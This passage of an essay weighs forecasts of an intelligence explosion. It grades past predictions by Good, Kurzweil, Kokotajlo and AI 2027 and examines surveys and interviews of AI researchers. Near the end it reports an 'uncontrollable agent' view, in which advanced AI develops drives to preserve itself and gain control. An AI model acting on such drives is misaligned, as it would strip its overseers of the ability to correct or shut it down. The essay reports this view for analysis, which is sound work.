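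In this scenario, economic growth becomes extraordinary while people still do more than half of the cognitive work, so the model can be tested before full automation. If AI reached the share of cognitive work it has in the scenario and growth stayed near its usual rate, the model would be wrong.

Poor measurement could also make the assumption harder to disprove. In Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don’t*, the Nobel laureate Michael Spence says that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. If so, ordinary GDP growth would not prove that daily life had stayed the same. But a proponent who predicts record growth cannot use this defence, because that prediction is about the statistics.

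### Change without an explosion

Smith has come to doubt that AI safety discussions should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near. Nordhaus's model gives one reason to agree. *Failed Singularity Model*, a response on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that economic growth in the simulation accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes". Capital improves by the same 10% every year, so there is no intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Growth accelerates because firms keep replacing labour with capital and invest the extra output in more capital. An economic singularity could therefore follow from steady progress, even if returns to research were too low for AI to speed up its own development.

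In the same simulation, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages rise faster and faster because total output grows so quickly. This result depends on workers remaining at least slightly useful to firms. People whom AI replaces in particular jobs can lose their income long before growth accelerates across the economy.

AI could change the economy considerably without a singularity. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI raises GDP by 8% and cuts employment in cognitive work by 4% by 2030. The median answers in their survey of US adults' expectations about AI were consistent with this scenario.

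## How earlier predictions from both camps turned out

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios run to 2030, so it is too early to score them. But proponents and sceptics have made predictions about AI with specific dates since the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. He claimed only that it was more probable than not, so this one failure is weak evidence about his judgement. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 55% chance, about 45% of them will not happen. Henry Adams expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, and he was wrong.

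Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He also wrote in that essay that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". Nobody had built a superintelligence by 2023, when that deadline passed, but it is hard to say whether he was right about the means. If somebody builds one in 2029 by scaling up the methods of 2023, Vinge's supporters could argue that the means already existed. The prediction of 2005 to 2030 is a better test because it concerns the arrival of the intelligence itself.

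In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions and judged 127, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. He counted three as wrong. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they judged fewer than half to be true. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. The volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false and about a quarter to be true or partly true.

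Part of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads the wording. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer that could perform 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009. When critics pointed out that no such machine existed, he replied that Google's network of computers counted as one. A forecaster grading his own predictions knows what he meant by a loose phrase and can usually find something that fits it. Volunteers have no stake in the result, but they may miss what the author meant.

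Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate the further ahead he looked, which is a reason for caution about his forecast of a singularity in 2045. But since 1999 he has kept to 2029 as the date for human-level AI, even when most researchers thought that was far too early. Because he hasn't moved the date, the forecast will be easy to score.

### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

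Kokotajlo expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then to let the chatbots write notes to themselves before answering, and then to combine several models into what he called "bureaucracies", which closely resemble today's AI agents. He also expected AI companies to earn enough in 2023 to recoup their training costs within about a year. He told Collier that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

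Kokotajlo was wrong about several other things. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and companies to train their agents on video games. He also expected AI propaganda to become so powerful that people with different politics would use separate versions of the internet by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but says its effect may be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. If an effect that large could go unnoticed, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the prediction.

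*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the scenario, 19 of them as completely right. The share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to five out of ten for 2023 and seven out of sixteen for 2024. This is a good result for a story in which each year builds on the one before, but the grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions were as vague as "The hype is building". The grader listed the claim that hype would begin to fade in 2024 among the worst misses, while a reader commented that it was exactly right.

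This scenario was also singled out in hindsight, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and this one is famous because its predictions turned out well. If a hundred people each wrote a scenario, the best would probably look impressive even if nobody had any special skill. A fairer test is how well the same forecaster does next time.

### AI 2027 so far

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published their next scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year.

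The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the group's own scenario by pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule and 50% means that they are moving half as fast as predicted. It put the overall pace at about 65% in February. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

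The overall figure depends on how the authors combined such results. They averaged across categories, such as revenue and computing power, because almost half of the individual predictions were about computing power and they did not want it to dominate the result. Averaging across individual predictions would have given 75%.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped some of the older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the new figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, though they wondered whether they had chosen a bad survey to measure it. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

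The AI 2027 team explains these choices openly, and each is defensible, but the team is grading its own work and outsiders might have chosen differently. An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, uses AI agents to gather evidence for and against each prediction. The person who runs it then approves a status, such as confirmed, on track, behind or not yet testable. "On track" is a judgement about the future, so it doesn't mean a prediction has come true. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the scenario's models before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

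In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI is making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This now puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance, which shows that proponents can also underestimate AI.

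The authors' expectations have also changed. In February Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and by August it was November 2027. In November everyone who wrote the new update expected AI to surpass human researchers at AI research during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed the work down. Someone who publishes several dates can later point to whichever was closest, so a fair score has to count every forecast, including those made with low confidence.

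### Forecasts that AI would progress slowly

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title was badly wrong if read as a prediction that progress would stop, since ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 four months later. Marcus's argument was narrower. He thought that making neural networks larger would not be enough to make them reliable, and that researchers would have to combine them with other methods. Today's models still make mistakes, and they owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning and to tools such as code interpreters.

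Most sceptics have not given probabilities, which makes them hard to score. The best numerical evidence comes from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars. They were not recruited as sceptics, but on AI they were more doubtful than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

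| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this very unlikely, though the experts gave it almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four misses in the table are all in the same direction, but they are not independent. Every forecast depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong on all four.

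In the same tournament, both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Across the 38 questions that could be scored, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

Later forecasts of AI's abilities were also often too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in 2026. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was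 one of the few people who expected it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

In a survey about AI progress in 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks overall. Their revenue forecasts were much too low.

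The leaders of AI companies have often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code that year. It also lists Hinton's much older advice to stop training radiologists. The site had settled only five forecasts, four of them wrong, and it deliberately picks the loudest forecasts, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about proponents in general. Amodei was wrong mainly about the date, since AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams. As a rough correction, Todd suggests that what a company leader predicts in six months will happen in six to eighteen.

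Cautious forecasters have done well on the economy. Todd and most others on the same forecasting panel correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also had no GDP growth from AI in 2026. Forecasters have therefore underestimated what AI can do much more than how quickly it changes the economy.

### What a good record can show

Proponents sometimes use their success with near-term predictions to support much larger claims. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland posted online, mentioned in its author description that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had "held up well". That is a reason to take him seriously. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this record should count, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the newer scenario is probably harder to get right because it includes more technological changes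 than the old one, among them an intelligence explosion.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views of the long-term risks. Picking the most accurate forecasters would therefore not have settled the argument. The finding does not show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, since nobody knows yet who is right about those risks.

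Near-term and long-term forecasts also test different assumptions. People who predicted chatbots, agents and high benchmark scores were right that progress would continue at the same pace. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next, and forecasts about mathematics competitions don't test that. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) makes a similar objection to the November update from the AI Futures Project. METR found that AI was speeding up AI research at one company. Even if AI comes to do all of that research, it may still lack the data it needs to become superhuman in other fields, and METR's findings don't show whether it will have that data.

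Sceptics can also be wrong about one prediction and right about another. Someone who thought in 2022 that an Olympiad gold medal was decades away could still be right that returns to research are too low for an intelligence explosion. But the error is a good reason to have less confidence in their argument, particularly if it depends on some ability that AI supposedly lacks. Naam, whose argument depends on measured returns, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and adds, "I could well be next."

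Sceptics can also build a good record easily, because anyone who has predicted each January that there would be no singularity that year has been right every time. Collier, who leans towards moderate views, observes that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that you would not live through the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster who always predicted this would have been wrong only when the Industrial Revolution happened, which was the event that mattered most.

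Few forecasts of the event itself have reached their deadlines:

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | End of 2000 | Did not happen |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | End of 2027 | Open |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
| Erdil: about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any expert | End of 2028 | Open |
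| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge: surprised if greater-than-human intelligence comes later | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

The next few years will therefore provide much better evidence than the past sixty, but a single result will not show conclusively who was the better forecaster. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. They score 0.04 and 0.36 if it doesn't happen, and 0.64 and 0.16 if it does. Either result would give one of them a better score, but it would not refute the other's forecast, because both people allowed for either outcome.

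## What surveys show AI researchers believe

Most AI researchers have never published a forecast of the singularity, and those who have may not be typical. Surveys are the main way to find out what the rest expect.

In 2009 a panel of leading researchers discussed the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Eric Horvitz, who set up the panel as AAAI president, later co-wrote the September 2026 paper on how automated research could trigger one. The panel's report summarised a discussion among invited experts, so it can't show how common their scepticism was among AI researchers.

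The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people invited (31%) replied. Asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. But 115 of the 170 had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and people who think AGI is unrealistic seldom attend conferences about it. Among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

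### Whether the explosion argument is right

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led a series of surveys that reduce this problem by inviting every author her team can reach from certain leading conferences. In 2016 the team wrote to people who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, both machine learning conferences. About 21% responded (352 people), and 232 of them answered a question about the intelligence explosion.

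The team gave respondents an argument in two steps. The first step was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. The second was that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The team then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

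| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

In 2016, half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the median answer was "about even" in 2016 and in two later surveys, and that a majority has chosen "about even" or higher since 2016. But in 2016 only about half chose "about even" or higher, while 71% chose "about even" or lower, so a sceptic could describe the same answers as a majority for doubt.

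People can also accept the argument without expecting an explosion. It assumes that AI does nearly all research, which they may think will never happen, and its conclusion is only that progress "could" become ten times faster. The surveys also asked what would happen after machines outperform people at every task. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. The typical respondent therefore thought superintelligence more likely than not within thirty years of human-level machines, but did not expect it to follow them quickly, whereas Good did.

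Only one of these medians had changed since 2016, and only by ten percentage points, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been released. Researchers' expectations about when AI would match people had changed much more.

### Two dates, 69 years apart

In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part. The team asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 1,714 answers, when combined, gave a 50% chance by 2047. The team also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. The 774 answers to this question gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

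The two dates seem incompatible. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do the surgeon's job too. In both questions, the team told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The team assigned questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between respondents. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

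Grace and her co-authors don't know why people gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who thought a war or a ban was likely had a reason to give a later date for occupations. The question about occupations also came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may have considered physical work only when answering about occupations, and some may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions.

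The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, giving years for fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Every task, giving probabilities for fixed years | 34 |
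| Every task, both versions combined | 24 |
| Every occupation | 93 |

The later journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also includes an indirect estimate. Respondents judged how much of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. Someone citing the survey for "what AI researchers think" could therefore choose almost any date from 2040 to 2116.

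The method of combining answers also affects the date. Grace's team fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, and the average reaches 50% in 2047. If three people give an event chances of 90%, 30% and 0%, the average is 40% but the median is 30%. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski finds that using medians would change the results considerably, but has very little confidence that it would improve them. He is much more confident that reports should show the range of answers, and also suggests combining the questions about tasks and occupations.

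Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions stayed almost the same. From 2022 to 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In the six years before that, the date for tasks had moved by only one year. Researchers in 2023 clearly expected faster progress than they had a year earlier, though the survey can't establish how soon they expected human-level AI.

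Researchers' more specific forecasts are another reason to be careful with the medians. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that AI would be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI solved such a problem within three years. When asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare). Proponents of an intelligence explosion expect almost the opposite order, with AI research automated early and many other jobs later.

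### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the people invited did not take part, so how well the results represent everyone invited depends on whether those people think like the participants. If half of the participants agree with a statement, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The extremes are very unlikely, but a bigger sample would not rule them out if the response rate stayed the same.

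Some people decline to answer surveys because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey because he disliked how its questions were framed. Critics also suspect that people who worry about AI are more eager to answer surveys about it.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the team paid participants, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The team also checked whether worried people had raised the estimates of extinction risk. Only about 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median 5% chance of human extinction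 or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

This is good evidence that a small group of campaigners did not produce the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about the forecast dates, which the check did not cover. The biases the team could measure look fairly small. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than others did. If they had taken part at the average rate, the combined date would probably have been slightly earlier.

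### Whether AGI is inevitable

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger survey, from June and July 2024. It uses 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers to a popular online repository since 2020. The respondents included researchers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

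The team at University College London sent 99,516 survey invitations and reports a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts the rate for the same data at 4%. The 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the researchers used only the completed answers of people who had ticked the consent box. That left 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Random error in a sample of that size is only about 1.5 percentage points either way, far less than the error that could arise if the other 96% hold different views.

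One survey question came close to the strong claim. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team deliberately did not define AGI, and the statement has no date, so even someone who expects AGI in 2300 could agree. Some respondents may also have taken "inevitable" to mean only "very likely". Even read strictly, the statement is only about whether machines will match people, not whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

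Researchers can think AGI is inevitable and still doubt the methods companies use today. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, part of the society's 2025 study of the future of AI research, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The two surveys asked different people, but if both results held in a single group, at least 27% of its members would think AGI is inevitable but unlikely to come from scaling current approaches.

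The question did not ask whether progress would stall, though sceptics often cite the 76% as evidence that it will. It is also unclear what would prove those respondents right. Much of the progress since then came from reinforcement learning, which some would call a new method and others a way of scaling up an old one. If more reinforcement learning led to AGI, these two groups could disagree about whether the majority had been wrong.

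The London team also asked respondents to name their greatest worry about AI. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The 3% figure is not enough to support that conclusion on its own, because a person can think superintelligence is likely and still worry more about fraud or propaganda. It is also compatible with the 2023 survey, in which at least 38% of respondents gave extinction or something equally bad a chance of 10% or more, because those respondents were estimating a probability, not naming their greatest worry.

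The two teams disagree about whether to ask researchers for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that the value of the London answers lay in showing how people close to the technology see its risks, "not in their predictive power". Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and probably not very reliable, but argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of well-informed people are better than unstated ones.

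### A panel that answers repeatedly

Most surveys record opinion once, or about once a year, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has answered new questions every month since 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology for the panel, along with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

The panel's median answers conceal large differences between experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but the most confident quarter put it at 81% or more and the least confident quarter at 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They disagreed this much despite having access to the same published evidence.

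In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, while the median superforecaster's date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Superforecasters had been more doubtful about AI than experts in the institute's 2022 tournament, so the order had reversed, at least on this question. The groups differed much less about the near future. Their median forecasts for the longest task an AI could complete at that success rate at the end of 2026 were all between three and four hours.

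Experts can also be wrong about the very near future. In an earlier round, the median expert expected that in 2026 the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exceeded the forecasts soon after the survey closed.

The institute's best-known result was poorly worded. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any software engineer, and a 28% chance of a "slow" scenario. But the question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out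 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. The institute revised its report.

A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the "slow" scenario describes a great deal of progress. People who expected less had no suitable option, and seeing such an ambitious scenario called "slow" may have raised their expectations.

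The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave 5%, while those who answered in odds gave 1 in 15 million, a number 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues, who discuss the same experiment, note that the participants were college graduates who had seen examples of unlikely events before giving odds. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers, but wording also affected their answers about tasks and occupations.

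### Whether to slow down

Surveys measure what researchers want more directly than they predict what will happen, because people know their own preferences best. These preferences also affect whether the assumption that nobody stops the process holds, because companies still need researchers to build new models.

In the 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current pace and 38% a faster one. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the London survey a year later, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed.

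In a survey reported by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Some of the large difference from the 35% in 2023 may come from who answered or from the wording, since the earlier question was about AI progress in general and what would make people optimistic. The 2026 figure also combines people who want companies to go somewhat more slowly with people who want them to stop.

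Wanting to slow AI development does not show that a researcher expects an intelligence explosion. A researcher who thinks the idea is nonsense might still want more time to deal with job losses or cybercrime. In the London survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than the others to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

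## Why researchers disagree: interviews and sociological studies

Surveys show how widely AI researchers disagree, but most don't record their reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked whether AI that automates AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, what might prevent one, and what evidence would change the interviewee's mind.

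Seven of the 25 worked at companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. The other five worked for other technology firms or for nonprofits.

### What the interviewees expected

All but one or two of the interviewees accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible, and 17 described a similar route to it, in which AI becomes good at programming, then does parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects alone. One company researcher defended the word "singularity" because it suggests "an event horizon", which is close to how Vinge used the word.

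Sixteen of the interviewees nevertheless gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen, including both proponents and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought that having ideas would be harder for AI.

Two people thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Suppose one idea in a thousand is valuable, and an AI judges 95% of ideas correctly, good or bad. Out of a thousand ideas, it would probably approve the good one, but it would also approve about 50 bad ones. A company would need dozens of experiments to find the good one, so poor judgement makes a shortage of computing power worse. The later test, in which Claude spent six days on research questions from unpublished papers, is consistent with this concern, since the agents managed the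 engineering but designed the research badly.

Some interviewees named results that would change their minds. A professor in China suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A PhD student suggested an AI that invents a new training method and shows that it works on a large model. A company researcher was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, and thought it might take five more doublings of about four months each, which would put it in the spring of 2027. People on both sides can check such results, though they might still disagree about what they imply.

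The sample can't show how common any of these opinions is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to an interview. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had already thought about the subject were therefore much more likely to take part than a typical AI researcher. Field identified the themes in the interviews without a second person to check them, and the team used Claude to sort people's positions for its charts.

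### Companies and universities

Most of the company researchers thought the path to automated AI research was already fairly clear and that steady improvement would be enough. Academics gave a wider range of answers, and several expected major obstacles. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change with no sudden breakthrough. The groups were so small that one person makes up 14% of the company researchers or 11% of the academics.

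Participants offered several explanations for the difference. A former company researcher said people inside the companies had seen how fast models improved and how often the arguments against further progress had failed. Others said strong believers leave universities to join the companies, and sceptical participants pointed out that companies have to impress investors. Social pressure may also contribute. Company leaders encourage staff to discuss recursive self-improvement, while a PhD student said academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

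If company researchers are more confident because they have better evidence, outsiders should move towards their view, but if the companies mostly attract people who already held that view, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Researchers could investigate which explanation is right by interviewing the same people before and after they change jobs. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion before joining OpenAI didn't get the idea from OpenAI's private data. A change of mind after joining would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the data or from colleagues. The four former company researchers in the study had mixed views, but this may be because doubters are more likely to leave.

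METR's later work gives some support to the view that researchers disagree because they have seen different evidence. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had been almost twice as fast since October 2025, just after the interviews ended. Company researchers who expected AI to speed up research soon were right, at least at Anthropic, but this doesn't show that they had good reasons at the time or that an intelligence explosion will follow. Company researchers and outsiders may also share less evidence in future. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

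Many senior academics also take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. The paper by Chan and colleagues lists 22 authors, 13 of whom give a university affiliation, including Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Only four list a technology company, and one of those also lists a university. The academics chose to put their names to the paper, so they don't represent academics in general, but they show that people with university careers can hold this view.

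The division may have more to do with being in Silicon Valley than with working for a company. The professor in China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies mainly want to make money from applications, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away or impossible. Participants from Germany and the United Kingdom also described more scepticism than in Silicon Valley. These are only a few people's impressions, but they are a reason to compare company researchers in several countries before attributing the difference to working for a company.

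### Two pictures of AI

Experts may also disagree because they imagine different kinds of machine. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers.

Field found that beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two views. People who thought future AI would be a tool with no goals of its own were also more likely to think that someone could always switch off a misbehaving AI and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other is the "uncontrollable agent" view, which is that advanced AI will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

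The groups' views overlapped. Of the respondents, 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Neither group's view of AI settles whether a singularity is likely. A tool with no goals could still write the code that trains a better tool, so someone who sees AI as a "controllable tool" can also expect an intelligence explosion.

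On a question closer to the singularity debate, only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Working in industry therefore did not by itself make people more optimistic about current methods. But the survey included only about 18 people from industry and covered engineers of all kinds, whereas the company researchers in the interviews worked for the leading developers.

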